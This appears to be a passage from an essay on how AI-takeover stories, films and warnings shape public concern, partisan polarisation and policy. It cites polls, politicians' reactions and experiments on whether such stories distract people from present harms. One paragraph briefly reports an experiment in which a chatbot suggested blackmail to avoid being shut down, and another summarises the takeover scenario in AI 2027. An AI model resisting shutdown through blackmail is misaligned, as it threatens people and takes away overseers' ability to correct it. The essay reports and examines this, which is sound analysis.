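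Worry about AI has become more politically divided since 2023. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken about ten days after Coxon's post, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This divide may matter more for policy than the average level of concern. A film whose makers seem to belong to one party could widen it, and the producers of *The AI Doc* said they had deliberately kept politics out of their film.

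### Presidents, senators and AI stories

Politicians reacted to Coxon within two days. Axios quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued for beating China in AI, calling the risks "dangerous and frightening". Congressman Ted Lieu renewed his call for a law requiring a way to switch off AI systems. Some of them had held these views for months, and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. The warning gave them an occasion to speak and may have changed Cruz's tone, but remarks to reporters don't commit them to a vote.

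In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he would have found plenty in the film to worry about.

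Reed's wording implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and the dates support this. Biden had met the heads of AI companies at the White House in May 2023, two months before the film opened, and his staff had been collecting safety promises from them since then. Reed also said that fake images of the president and a demonstration of voice cloning had made an impression on him. The film may have added some urgency to an order that his officials were already writing. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

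In May 2025, JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had published that April. In the scenario, an American company automates its own research while China races to catch up. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

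Vance read a warning about a race and returned to the reason for racing. That is a fair reading of a scenario in which China is a few months behind, and it resembles Reagan's conclusion, after *The Day After*, that the country needed its deterrent. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan that Trippenbach and colleagues describe as favouring speed over reducing risk. Harris seems to have had this problem in mind when he told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race will change once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to each other. A story about AI takeover could encourage either fear, and its writer has some control over which.

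### Do these stories mislead or distract?

Critics object that takeover stories are entertaining but bad evidence. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of an imminent danger to humanity. Several staff at the leading companies have since publicly disagreed, and the dispute is partly about what counts as imminent. Even so, the average researcher in the 2023 survey thought extinction possible but unlikely. That view is compatible with a film in which AI might kill everyone, but not with one in which it obviously will.

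The market for online video pushes makers the other way. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views. He has since moved towards stories of how an AI might take over the world. The murder detail was real but evidently not the paper's main finding, and viewers drawn in by it may misunderstand the rest of the study.

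Critics think AI companies also have an interest in such stories. Axios writes that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, people hear either hypocrisy or marketing. Others in the industry think the warnings do harm. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers" for incendiary rhetoric. The Inquirer reports that somebody using the suspect's name had written on Substack about Soares's book. This doesn't show that the book led to the attack, but it is a reason for authors to say plainly that violence won't help.

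Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by automated systems. The claim that talk of extinction causes this distraction is the best-tested objection to it. In three experiments published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained just as concerned about present harms. Every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

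This is stronger evidence than the Harvard survey or Wilson's pilot, because the samples were large and participants were randomly assigned what to read. It does not settle how a film would affect people, since a headline takes seconds to read, while a two-hour drama might push other worries aside for an evening. The experiments also did not follow people long enough to see whether months of stories about extinction would reduce their concern about other problems.

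Some critics mean a different kind of distraction. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. Officials now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, she said, when the effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint is about lawmakers, who have limited time and staff, so it can't be tested by surveying the public. The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute has recruited labour unions to a declaration that calls for AI companies to be held accountable as well as for human control of AI. But they chose to combine the causes, and Hickok is concerned about officials who treat AI safety as the other side's issue.
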